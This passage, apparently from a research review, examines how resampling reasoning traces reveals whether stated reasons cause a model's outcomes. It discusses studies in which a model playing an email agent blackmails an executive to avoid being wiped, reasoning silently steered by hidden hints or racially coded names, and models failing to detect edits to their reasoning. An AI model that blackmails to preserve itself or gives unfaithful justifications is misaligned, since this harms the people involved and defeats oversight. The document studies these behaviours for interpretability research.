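Without the false correction, continuations from the same points were right 94.4% of the time. The false correction had almost no effect on the model's final answers, though a researcher who looked only at forced answers would conclude that it had overturned them. Some of the forced wrong answers may be copied from the inserted sentence, which names an answer just before the model has to give one. The experiment covers one small model on school mathematics, but it shows that the two procedures can give very different results, so branches are needed to establish that an outcome is settled.

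### Telling a new method from new wording

Branches can differ meaningfully before the answer is settled, but measuring this requires a rule for what counts as a different method. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts two correct solutions as different if they diverge meaningfully in mathematical tools, problem setup, or viewpoint (for example, coordinates versus pure geometry). Annotators compared 80 pairs of solutions, with two people per pair, and agreed on 80% of the pairs.

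Standard measures of text similarity often contradicted these judgements. Correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text even when their methods differ, because they restate the same conditions and format the answer in the same way. In a typical problem, about 61% of the words overlapped. Edits such as rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, which change the text but not the method, were also enough to make solutions that used the same method look less similar than solutions that used different methods.

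Calibrated embeddings can still group solutions by method. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) removes the final answers, groups the remaining text by embedding, and sets the cutoff using pairs labelled by mathematicians. On new pairs, precision was 0.88 and recall was 0.84. Lee and colleagues instead used GPT-5.2 to group the solutions, and its groupings matched the human labels 85% of the time. Both approaches make enough errors that small differences in the number of methods mean little.

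### Ten branches, two methods, one answer

Suppose we cut the counting problem's trace after the sentence about the 25 multiples of 4 and sample ten new branches, which all answer 33. Seven subtract the 8 multiples of 12, as the original trace did, and three count only the multiples of 6 that are not multiples of 4.

The outcome distribution is 100% for 33, so measured by answers, there is no variation at all. Measured by wording, there are probably ten different texts. A count of methods gives two. *EliteReplay* (2026) uses a measure called U@k, the expected number of different correct strategies in a random subset of k samples. If nₛ of n samples are correct and use strategy s, then

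U@k = Σ [ 1 − C(n − nₛ, k) / C(n, k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the sum runs over the strategies. For two branches out of these ten, the common method contributes 1 − 3/45 and the rare one 1 − 21/45, for a total of about 1.47. For five branches, the total is 1.92. The chance of at least one right answer is 100% in both cases, so it can't register the second method.

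The second method differs in content from the first because it never uses the number of multiples of 12. A mistake in that number would make the first method's answer wrong but would not affect the second's. A strict judge might still treat them as one method, since both add to 25 the number of multiples of 6 not already in the list, and the first just finds that number by subtraction. Whether they count as one method or two depends on how fine a distinction the researcher needs.

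Forcing the model to answer at the cut helps show whether either method produced the answer. If the forced answer is already 33, both methods may be justifications after the fact, but if it is 25, the branches contain two ways of doing work that was still needed.

The earlier set of ten branches shows the reverse, because its wrong answers came from mistakes in applying the usual method. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) instructs its judge not to count minor bugs, or different answers from the same method, as diversity. *DyJR* (2026) likewise merges solutions that differ only in arithmetic errors or the order of the calculations. By these rules, the earlier set also contains two methods, although its branches give three different answers.

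If the model uses a method in 10% of branches, there is about a 35% chance that none of ten branches will use it, and about a 19% chance with 16 branches.

### Reinforcement learning and the number of methods

Many reasoning models learn partly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which makes the models more likely to use methods that work. Lee and colleagues counted the methods in 16 correct solutions before and after such training, using 469 MATH problems for which they had confirmed at least three workable methods.

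| Model | Methods before | Methods after | Right on one attempt, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.30 | 1.79 | 15.2% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.96 | 1.76 | 19.1% | 37.1% |

Even before training, 16 correct solutions contained only about two methods. The figures after training come from GRPO, a widely used algorithm. The team also trained both models with three GRPO variants that reward varied solutions. All six results were lower than the untrained model's, and four were lower than ordinary GRPO's. These variants reward differences in embeddings, wording or equations, so a model can earn the reward by writing out the same method differently.

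*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) also found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses to a fixed prompt became less varied in wording, logic and meaning during training. *DyJR* compared 16 attempts at each of 50 problems and found fewer strategies after reinforcement learning than before it, even with a training method designed to preserve variety.

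Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, avoided the difficulty of judging methods by using Countdown, a puzzle for which a program can list every solution. The player must reach a target using each given number once. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 make 24 as 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, and sampled 320 attempts per puzzle at several stages of training.

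By step 50, training had raised the share of all valid solutions that the model found from 10% to 34%, because the untrained model rarely wrote an answer in the required format. Between steps 50 and 275, that share fell to 11%, while success on a single attempt rose from 5% to 29%. The share halved even on puzzles that the model could solve at every stage.

The chance of solving a puzzle through a particular opening, meaning a first number and operation, is

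P(solve through b) = P(start with b) × P(reach a valid solution after b)

The model could have become less likely to start these solutions or less able to finish them. Zhou and Li tested this by writing the opening for the model, with text such as "Let me try: 4 ×". For openings that the trained model rarely used, this raised the rate of valid solutions from 1.8% to 21.2%. At step 50, the same help had produced a rate of 11.3%. The model had become better at finishing these solutions, even though it had almost stopped starting them. The routes remained usable, although the model still failed about four times in five with this help.

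This affects where to cut a trace. If most of the variety comes from the first move, branches from any later cut will share that move and mostly stay within one family of solutions. All the method counts above come from complete solutions sampled from the prompt. Branches from halfway through a trace probably contain fewer methods, so a low count there would be poor evidence that the model can produce only one.

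The narrowing may also depend on the type of training. Zhou and Li found that a model trained on example solutions kept more than twice the coverage, and that one family of models gained accuracy through several training stages without losing variety in its early steps.

### One settled procedure or few sensible routes

Separate traces can overlap heavily even while the answer is still changing. Scalena and colleagues collected the intermediate guesses that gpt-oss-20b gave when forced to answer before the boundary, and compared them across independent traces of the same MATH-500 problem. The median Jaccard similarity was 0.71. This measure divides the number of guesses two traces share by the number of distinct guesses across both, so two traces with six distinct guesses each would score 0.71 if they shared five.

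When traces share only the prompt, a saved prefix can't explain the similarities between them. The model may be following a settled procedure, so that new random draws change little besides the wording. Or the problem may have few sensible ways to solve it, so that any competent solver would pass through the same intermediate results.

The guesses don't support one explanation over the other. Many are probably partial results, so two methods can share most of their guesses. In the counting problem, a model forced to answer after sentence 2 may say 25, and it may do the same in any other trace that begins with the multiples of 4, whatever method follows. Gemma-4 gave partial results as guesses on AIME, such as 21 in a solution that ended with 21 + 56 − 7 = 70. The median also depends on how the calculation treats pairs in which a trace has no intermediate guess.

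Comparing traces across models would help explain the overlap. If traces from gpt-oss-20b overlapped as much with another model's traces as with each other, the problem itself would be the more likely cause, although models trained on similar data may also share habits. Much lower overlap between models would suggest a procedure particular to gpt-oss-20b.

It is even more useful to know how many methods could solve a problem. Lee and colleagues selected problems with at least three workable methods each, and the trained models used fewer than two methods across 16 correct solutions. The same models used more methods before training, so the choice of problems can't fully explain the narrow range. However, GPT-5.2 had proposed the methods on request, and some may be workable methods that few people would choose.

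Researchers can test the remaining possibility, that the model can't carry out an unused route, by giving it the start of that route, as Zhou and Li did. If the model succeeds, the route was available and the model wasn't choosing it. Failure is harder to interpret unless someone has checked that the route leads to a solution. Researchers could also change the problem so that the usual method becomes awkward. With a limit of 20 instead of 100, listing the numbers divisible by 4 or 6 is quicker than subtracting an overlap. If the model switches to listing, it was probably choosing a method to suit the problem. If it still subtracts the overlap in nearly every branch, it is more likely to be following a fixed procedure.

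## Do the reasons stated in a branch cause its outcome?

A model may write "I must avoid being shut down" and then send a threatening email. If it would have sent the same email without writing that sentence, the sentence did not cause the email, even if it describes a real motive. Macar and colleagues tested whether such sentences cause the outcome by removing them and resampling the rest of the trace.

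In the main scenario, adapted from earlier research published by Anthropic, the model plays Alex, an AI that handles email at a consulting firm. The inbox shows that Kyle Johnson, the chief technology officer, will wipe Alex at 5 pm, about seven minutes after the session starts, and that he is having an affair. The prompt includes an instruction to consider how the model's situation affects its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

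### Removing an idea that keeps coming back

Since a model can restate a removed idea a few sentences later, Macar and colleagues keep removing it until it stays away:

1. Cut the trace just before the target sentence and sample a continuation.
2. Compare every new sentence with the target and find the closest match.
3. If the match is close enough, count one round, cut at the match and sample again.
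4. Stop when no new sentence is close enough, or after a maximum number of rounds.

The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. In the counting problem, suppose the target sentence subtracts the 8 multiples of 12. The first continuation has "That makes 41" in its place, but soon includes a remark that some numbers are in both lists. A second continuation, started just before that remark, ends with the answer 41 and no mention of the overlap. The idea came back once, so the target sentence's resilience is 1.

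Sentences count as matches if their similarity under an embedding model exceeds the median. The weaknesses of sentence filters matter more here because the program compares the target with every later sentence. If each of 50 unrelated sentences had a 2% chance of passing as a match, at least one would pass in 64% of branches. Plans to email Kyle also share vocabulary with much of what follows in this scenario, which may partly explain their resilience. The published pseudocode cuts at the closest match rather than the first, so an earlier, looser restatement can stay in the kept text.

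The second measure, counterfactual++ importance, uses only branches in which the idea never returns. For a sentence S at position i,

importance++(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ S for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

where Tⱼ is the sentence at position j of the new branch, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the ordinary formula. The condition starts at position i, so it doesn't affect the prefix. If a model writes "My goal is survival" in sentences 5 and 20, removing the second statement leaves the first in place. Macar and colleagues describe the content as absent from the entire trace, but this is only true when the target is the first statement of the idea.

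### What the blackmail study found

The team collected 20 traces from each of four models, all ending in blackmail, and sampled 100 branches per sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, finding leverage, making a plan or expressing self-preservation.

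Self-preservation sentences disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other type in all four models. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Plans were harder to remove and had larger effects when the model abandoned them. All the types scored about the same under ordinary counterfactual importance, so this ranking depends on excluding branches where the idea returns.

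With two possible outcomes, a score of 0.001 to 0.003 nats corresponds to moving a 50% blackmail rate by about 2 to 4 percentage points. That is lower than the roughly 0.01 nats expected from noise alone with 100 branches per side. The team may have pooled branches from many sentences, which would reduce the noise. Or the outcome may already have been nearly certain at many of the tested positions, where no sentence could score highly. In that case, the low scores would partly reflect where self-preservation sentences occur.

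The low score for self-preservation is more convincing because plans that emphasize survival are also labelled as self-preservation. Some of those plans should be influential, which would raise the score. Inserting self-preservation sentences, whether sampled or handwritten, also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate.

Macar and colleagues conclude in the conference abstract that self-preservation sentences are not a meaningful driver of blackmail. They are more cautious in the paper's discussion, where they call this a null finding. They say it is not definitive evidence about self-preservation in current models, because they observed only the text and the behaviour, and a model's internal representations may not match what it writes.

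This caution is justified, because the emails about the wipe remain in the prompt for every branch. A model can be inclined to avoid the wipe without writing that down, and deleting the statement leaves everything that prompted it. The experiment therefore tests only whether the statement affects the outcome. To test whether the motive does, researchers could remove the threat of the wipe from the emails, keep the affair, and see whether the model still blackmails Kyle.

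Macar and colleagues argue that text and internal processing often correspond, especially in complex situations where a model has to write down its goals and conclusions to reason further. Their argument seems more plausible for a plan with several steps than for the wish to keep running, which the model could infer from the emails at any point.

### The cost of keeping only some branches

Counterfactual++ importance selects branches by what happens after the replaced sentence, which can make a sentence look influential when it has no effect. Suppose a researcher cuts a trace just before a plan to threaten Kyle. Half of the new branches discuss his affair, and half discuss an appeal to the board. Suppose also that 80% of the affair branches and 10% of the board branches end in blackmail, whether or not the trace states the plan. The overall rate is then 45%.

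If the model states the plan in 90% of affair branches and 10% of board branches, filtering out the branches that state it also removes most of the affair branches. The remaining branches are mostly about the board, and only 17% of them end in blackmail. The plan therefore scores about 0.18 nats, although by assumption it has no effect.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give a formula for this kind of shift. Let B be 1 if a branch ends in blackmail and K be 1 if the filter keeps it. Then

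rate among kept branches − rate among all branches = Cov(B, K) / P(K = 1)

In the example, this is −0.14 / 0.5, or −28 points. The formula is simple algebra, so it holds for any filter. Pan and Pan studied a different filter, which keeps only the tasks a model originally answered correctly. They edited arithmetic tasks and measured how often the model's answer changed as it should. For GLM-5.3, the rate was 7.4 points higher on the correctly answered tasks than on all 1,000, and the gap was positive in all four model deployments they tested.

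He, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* that an analyst estimating how one step affects a coding agent's result should hold fixed only the history before that step, because that step partly causes the later ones. They also found that language model judges systematically shifted blame to different steps when they could see what came afterwards.

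Applying these points to counterfactual++ importance is an inference from its formula. The size of any distortion depends on what share of branches the filter discards. Discarding 5% of branches can change the blackmail rate by at most 5 percentage points, whereas discarding 90% could change it by up to 90. Self-preservation sentences are the easiest to remove, so the null result for self-preservation is probably less affected than the finding that plans matter. The distortion could hide a real effect of self-preservation only if it cancelled that effect almost exactly in all four models.

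The measured effect of plans may be partly an artifact of the method. A trace that leads to blackmail often includes a draft of the threatening email, which will resemble a plan to send one. Excluding branches with sentences similar to the plan therefore excludes many branches that end in blackmail.

A researcher can avoid this bias by redrawing only the sentence that brings the idea back and then letting the model continue, because each redraw depends only on the text before it. In the example, half of the branches would still discuss the affair, and the blackmail rate would correctly stay at 45%. The resilience procedure comes close to this, since it cuts again at the closest match instead of discarding the whole branch. The formula for counterfactual++ importance doesn't show which branches the team used. The bias may be small if those branches had gone through all the necessary rounds,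 but it could be as large as in the example if the team used only the branches where the idea happened not to return. The limit on the number of rounds also reintroduces some selection by dropping the branches where the idea is most persistent.

### Reasoning written under a hidden hint

Nobody knows the model's true motive in the blackmail study, but researchers can use hints to test a cause they control. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with and without a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They sampled 100 answers under each condition and selected 40 problems on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each problem, they picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

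They then copied the first sentence of the trace into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 branches. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on to the end of the trace. The hint could now affect the branches only through the copied text. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a July 2025 post about the same experiments, gives the illustration of a model that might produce the hinted answer 30% of the time with the first 8 sentences of a 30-sentence trace, compared with 10% without them.

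The hinted answer became more common as the team copied more of the trace. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. Across all the traces they collected, "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

The copied text can clearly influence the answer. But some rise in the rate was inevitable, because the team chose traces that ended in the hinted answer. The gradual shape of the rise, rather than a single jump, is more informative.

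*Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, an undated personal blog post, repeated the experiment by giving the 14-billion-parameter model's traces to two smaller models. With the full trace, the rate of hinted answers rose from 29% to 93% for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and from 31% to 77% for Qwen3-1.7B. The blogger then gave both models reasoning that had been written without a hint and had led to the right answer. This raised the rate of right answers from 33% to 91% for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and from 36% to 84% for Qwen3-1.7B.

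Correct and misleading reasoning thus had about equally strong effects, so a rising curve is not a sign of a hidden hint, at least in these small models. A closer control would use traces in which the original model reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If those traces produced the same curves, the gradual rise would reflect how text leads to an answer in general rather than anything specific to hints.

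The blog post also reports that the original data contains duplicates, so its 47 problems cover only 38 different questions. The evidence from the 40 problems may therefore come from fewer than 40 independent questions. On the 28 questions in both studies, the 14-billion-parameter model gave the wrong answer 30% of the time even without a hint or any copied text. So the hints mostly pushed the model towards answers it was already fairly likely to give.

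### Biased reasoning or a justification?

Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". At each step, the model can recall different facts, phrase them differently or go back, and the hint slightly changes the odds of each choice. An argument for the hinted answer might have a 5% chance of appearing without the hint and 10% with it, and many such changes add up over a long trace. On this view, the reasoning is biased but real, because each step still affects the next.

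The July 2025 post offers some further support. The sentences that most increased the rate of hinted answers also tended to be the ones the hint made most likely. Hints also made the model less likely to correct questionable statements, but the experiments gave no evidence that this explains the whole effect. The researchers had a hunch that individual tokens become only slightly more likely, for example 15% instead of 10%, but had not tested it systematically.

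These nudges are hard to see in the text. In informal tests, other models, including more capable ones, often accepted the flawed reasoning even though they could easily answer the question alone. A classifier using only word frequencies distinguished hinted from unhinted traces with 65% to 75% accuracy.

The rival explanation is that the model chooses the hinted answer first and then writes a justification for it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of such rationalisation on realistic prompts with no planted hint. When asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, models sometimes wrote superficially coherent arguments for contradictory answers.

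Macar and colleagues point out that hints fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time, which they take as evidence for biased reasoning. But these failures are weak evidence about what happens when a hint succeeds, because a model could ignore the hint in most runs and adopt its answer immediately in the others. The study examined only traces that ended in the hinted answer.

The gradual curve doesn't answer the question either. A lawyer who knows from the start which side to argue still presents the case one point at a time, and may persuade a listener gradually. The model without the hint is like the listener, so its branches show how persuasive the text is, not when the original model chose its answer. A better test would leave the hint in the prompt, cut each trace after a sentence or two, and resample. If nearly all the branches gave the hinted answer, the model had effectively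 chosen it by then. If the rate was still well below 100% and rose with later cuts, the outcome still depended on the reasoning that followed.

Copying text into a prompt without the hint also misses any effect of the hint that doesn't pass through the text. For hints that the reasoning doesn't mention, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) estimates both the direct effect on the answer and the effect through the reasoning. The direct effect was usually larger for hints placed in a question's metadata, while the effect through the reasoning was generally larger for hints in the form of black squares. With the metadata hints, Qwen-3-32B's reasoning made the hinted answer less likely. A single explanation is therefore unlikely to cover every kind of hint.

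The most direct evidence for early choices comes from Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso's *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026). They trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations just before it began to reason. They tested five instruction-tuned models on four kinds of yes-or-no questions. The probes' AUROC was usually above 0.9, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning generally improved accuracy most.

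Cox and colleagues also pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the models wrote. This often changed the answer, and the reasoning then contained either false premises or a conclusion that did not follow. In one example, a model supported the new answer by claiming that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

This shows that a preference for an answer can distort the reasons a model gives. But the push acted on every token as the model wrote, so it could also have worked as a strong nudge. In another test, Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a misleading version. This changed more than half of the answers for every model on questions about anachronisms, where the probes predicted the answer almost perfectly. An answer can be predictable before the reasoning starts and still change if the text points to a different one.

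The models in this study had at most 9 billion parameters and were not reasoning models. In the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested, steering the activations rarely changed the answer. For the hint study, biased reasoning better explains why a hint changes the odds of an answer without determining it. Some individual traces may still be justifications of an answer chosen early.

### Reasons for rejecting a job applicant

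Macar and colleagues also studied incomplete reasons. They asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job, using eight résumés and varying only the name on each to suggest a Black or white man or woman. They generated 500 traces for each combination of résumé and name, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences within each résumé. A group's effect is the average change in the chance of an interview after the model writes a sentence from that group.

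Reminding itself that the question was only whether to interview the candidate made the model more likely to say yes for all eight résumés, by up to 7.5 points. Other effects are harder to interpret. The paper names being overqualified as a common reason for rejection, but "So maybe he's overqualified" is among the sentences with the most positive effects for four résumés. "The candidate is John Smith", which contains no argument, had effects from −2.6 to +1.5 points. Effects of one or two points may therefore reflect noise or a sentence's position more than its content.

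Sentences with a more positive or negative effect tended to differ in how often they appeared for Black women and white men, though the correlation was modest (0.25). If the model mentions a candidate's seniority more often for one group, that reason may really lower the chance of an interview, but the trace never shows that the candidate's name made the model more likely to mention it.

The team estimates that the sentences account for an average of 77.5% of the name's total effect. This estimate comes from a regression on which sentences appeared in the original traces, not from resampling. It was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. A regression can also attribute part of the effect to sentences that merely announce a decision. Macar and colleagues note that "Therefore, the answer is no" precedes a rejection 99% of the time but has almost no causal effect. If the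 regression included such sentences, 77.5% overstates how much of the bias works through the stated reasons.

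## Does it matter who wrote the prefix?

Several of the experiments so far inserted text that the model had not written into its reasoning, such as false corrections, the openings of solutions and passages about unrelated questions. For an ordinary transformer, who wrote the text can't itself make a difference, because the text is the model's whole state. If a researcher types exactly the sentence that the model would have written, the branches come from the same distribution. Authorship matters only because people and other models tend to write differently from the model.

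On-policy and off-policy text therefore differ in how plausible the words are at that point. Any particular sentence is fairly improbable, even one the model wrote. If a model gives each token of a ten-token sentence a probability of 60%, the chance of the whole sentence is 0.6%. If it gives each token 20%, the chance is about one in ten million, which is 59,000 times lower. Top-p sampling makes some handwritten sentences impossible to generate.

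In the counting problem, suppose a researcher adds "Maybe the overlap doesn't matter" after sentence 2. The model may accept this and answer 41. It may instead write "Wait, it does matter" and subtract the overlap, in which case the planted mistake has made the right answer more likely. Or it may go on to the multiples of 6 as if the sentence weren't there. The model could respond in any of these ways without suspecting that someone has edited its reasoning.

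### Planting doubts in the blackmail scenario

Macar and colleagues compared the effects of on-policy and off-policy sentences in the blackmail scenario and a related whistleblowing scenario. They used sentences that might deter the model, including doubts, ethical concerns, possible consequences and suggestions of another approach. In each trace, they picked the five positions with the highest counterfactual importance. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or came from other models' traces or the same model's other runs. For the on-policy sentences, they sampled candidates at the position itself and kept those whose embeddings were close to the intended meaning.

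They then compared the 128 characters (roughly 20 words) before each insertion with the 128 after it. The table includes a similar test on MATH problems. In the cases the table leaves out, the model referred to the inserted sentence but continued its original line of reasoning.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed | MATH: no effect | MATH: plan changed |
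|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored off-policy sentences more than twice as often as on-policy ones. But on-policy sentences changed the plan only 3 to 5 percentage points more often. Most of the difference arose because the model more often mentioned on-policy sentences without changing its plan (21% of the time, compared with about 10% for off-policy sentences).

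Off-policy and on-policy sentences differed more in their effects on the outcome. The rates of blackmail and whistleblowing mostly changed little after off-policy sentences, whereas on-policy sentences lowered them substantially, in some cases to zero. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions. Since off-policy sentences changed the immediate plan in more than 60% of cases, the model must often have returned to its earlier plan later in the trace.

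The reason the on-policy sentences worked better is less clear. In one published example, the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this" follows a statement that only Kyle can start the wipe. That statement came from an email the model had read, and there was little reason to doubt it. In an on-policy example, "However, that's speculative" follows a guess that Kyle's lover might have his passcode, and the model then moves on to a different plan. The on-policy sentence responds to the guess before it, whereas the handwritten one could follow almost any statement. A handwritten sentence that responded to the same guess might work just as well.

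Macar and colleagues made a partial check by giving an AI agent access to token probabilities when it constructed the sentences. The agent's sentences were still less effective than the sampled ones, and the researchers conclude that matching the model's distribution matters more than raw token probability. However, a generic sentence can be quite probable but irrelevant to the plan, so relevance could still explain the difference. The on-policy method may also favour certain positions, because a batch of candidates is more likely to include a doubt where the model was already likely to express doubt about its plan. The outcome may be easier to change at those positions.

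The finding holds only partly on MATH, where the model ignored on-policy sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context, which makes sense because a reminder to check the work fits almost anywhere in a calculation. But on a separate 0-to-5 scale of local effect, on-policy sentences scored highest in MATH as well, at 3.84 against 3.49 to 3.59 for the other types. The two measures rank the sentences differently, so the experiment doesn't establish that off-policy text is always weaker.

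Sentences from the same model's other runs did no better in the blackmail scenario than sentences from other models. Text can be off-policy even if the model wrote it. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) interrupted 15 open-weight models with their own reasoning about a different question. On maths problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts, average accuracy fell from 100% to 74.9%, with individual models ranging from 29.3% to 98.4%.

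### Can a model tell that someone edited its reasoning?

A model that noticed an edit might behave differently because it suspected a test. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four large open-weight models could notice edits: gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. They used questions from GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and AIME 2025, and edited half of the reasoning traces. They inserted an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest, deleted the second half of the trace, paraphrased the text or substituted another model's reasoning.

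Models detected edits no better than chance when the prompt didn't mention that there might be any, so the main tests included a warning. Even then, accuracy was usually only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, and often not significantly above it. Several models did little better than chance even when half of the reasoning was missing. Models did no better, and sometimes worse, when asked to look for edits while they were still reasoning rather than afterwards.

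The models were also poor at finding the edit when told there was one. They located the Amazon sentence in 42.5% to 89.5% of MMLU-Pro cases, but a deleted or paraphrased step in fewer than 10%. The Amazon sentence is easy to spot because it is unrelated to the question. When Napa and colleagues replaced it with a non sequitur on the question's topic, detection fell well below 50%, which is odd because the test was balanced and a model that always answered "no" would score 50%.

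Models detected edits about as well in other models' reasoning as in their own. Napa and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models rely on a general ability to spot abnormal reasoning and have no special knowledge of their own style. The evidence is weaker than that, because a careful reader could notice either of the two edits tested, the Amazon sentence and the missing half, without knowing who wrote the rest.

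Substituting another model's entire trace is a better test of whether a model can recognise its own style, and accuracy there was also low. In two of the successes the paper describes, Qwen3-235B identified a contradiction between the reasoning and the answer options or their letters, not a style that resembled another model's. The samples were also small, so a model's slight ability to recognise its own reasoning could easily go undetected. The 95% margin around an accuracy of 50% is about 7 points with 200 questions and about 18 with AIME's 30.

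### Detection that models seldom volunteer

Some closed models do considerably better. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected everyday questions that a model always answered the same way, such as whether it would choose indie games or blockbusters. They began its reasoning or its reply with an argument for the other option, let it continue, and asked whether it had written everything itself. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged about 35% of the planted reasoning and none of its own untouched text. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on planted and untouched text, was 68%, and rose to 96% when it could reason before judging the text.

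Formatting may explain much of this success. Claude's interface does not let users plant text in the model's real chain of thought, so the team put it in the visible reply, inside a tag that marked it as thinking. When Opus 4.5 flagged planted thinking, 97% of its explanations cited an unusual structure, mainly this tag, which the model rarely writes when answering casual questions. These explanations may not give the real reasons for its verdicts, but a visible tag is an obvious clue.

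The team ran a more controlled test on 14 models, with 2,772 items built from 198 existing conversations. In most items, they replaced one of the assistant's messages with text from another source, and they asked each model how likely it was that the message came from elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. Three GPT models scored below 0.5, which means they tended to rate the original messages as more likely to come from elsewhere than the replacements.

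When the models were told only to continue the conversation, fewer than 1% of each model's replies mentioned tampering, whether or not there had been any. *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, another recent test, also relies on unprompted reactions.

 The 2026 paper that introduced it explains that yes-or-no questions about tampering are unreliable, because models lean towards answering "yes".

### How the two results fit together

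The studies agree more than their headline figures suggest. In both, models hardly ever raised the matter themselves, and their success at detection depended on the clues available. The studies also tested different models. Napa and colleagues could use only open-weight models, and the open-weight models in Wang and colleagues' preference test had detection rates near zero under the standard question.

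The 0.80 for Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't measure recognition of its own writing either. The original messages came from existing datasets, so the model hadn't written any of the assistant messages in the conversation. It had to notice that one message didn't match the others, which is the general ability that Napa and colleagues describe.

Some evidence suggests that Claude models are sensitive to style. Wang and colleagues had other models reword the planted text while keeping its arguments. The rewording multiplied the odds of a flag by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5, but had no effect on Gemini 3 Flash. For a model that flags 10% of texts, multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises the rate to about 34%.

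That sensitivity doesn't mean models can reliably recognise their own writing. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were asked whether texts came from a human or an AI, they attributed at most 7% and 14% of their own messages, respectively, to an AI. In one example from Wang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake when shown a successful coding session by Claude Sonnet 4.5, claiming to remember the whole thinking process. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) argues that models recognise and react to their own output, but its detection prompt tells the model there is a 50% chance of planted text and lists the signs to look for.

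For resampling, the more important finding is that a model can reject planted text without flagging it. Opus 4.5 did this in 25% of the cases with planted reasoning, usually by reconsidering or drifting back to its normal preference. A researcher therefore can't assume that an edit had its full effect just because the model didn't flag it. Rewording the text had little consistent effect on how often models rejected it. They rejected it far more often when it went against their preference, which is partly unavoidable because a model with a stable preference tends to return to it.

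### When another model's reasoning helps

Models often benefit from text they didn't write. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four weaker models reasoning from three stronger ones. With the complete trace, the weaker models came, on average, within 0.2 percentage points of the stronger models' accuracy on AIME. Without it, SmolLM3-3B, one of the weaker models, solved only 40% of those problems, while the stronger models solved 70% to 84%.

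A complete trace usually contains the answer, so the weaker models could be copying it. To test this, the team divided each trace into ten parts and gave the weaker models longer and longer prefixes. When a weaker model had to answer at once, 94.5% of its first correct answers on AIME came only after the prefix had stated the answer. When it could keep reasoning, 88.1% of its first correct answers came before the prefix had stated it.

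The second figure overstates the help, because the weaker models could solve some problems without it. They also had many chances to succeed. A model with a 20% chance at each of ten prefixes would be right at least once 89% of the time, although Cheng and colleagues reduced the role of luck by taking a majority vote at each prefix. They also looked separately at 494 prefixes that did not yet contain the answer, from problems the weaker model had failed without help. About half supplied an approach, such as a useful equation, and about half supplied intermediate results. These labels are rough, since the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 they checked.

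A prefix from a stronger model gives limited help on hard problems. Li and Goyal gave weaker models up to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning trace on problems that the weaker models had solved at most once in eight attempts. On the maths problems that were this hard for all ten models tested, no model solved more than 9.2%. On each model's own set of hard problems, the highest solve rate was 35%. Another model's prefix seems to help most when the remaining work is already within the model's ability.

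### Which claims need an unedited prefix

Transfer experiments use a foreign prefix to test what a model can do with an idea once it has one. Foreign prefixes are also suitable for testing whether a model can recover from a mistake. Zhou and Li wrote the openings of Countdown solutions for their model and found that it could still finish routes it had almost stopped choosing. They could not use those branches to measure how often the model would choose those routes itself.

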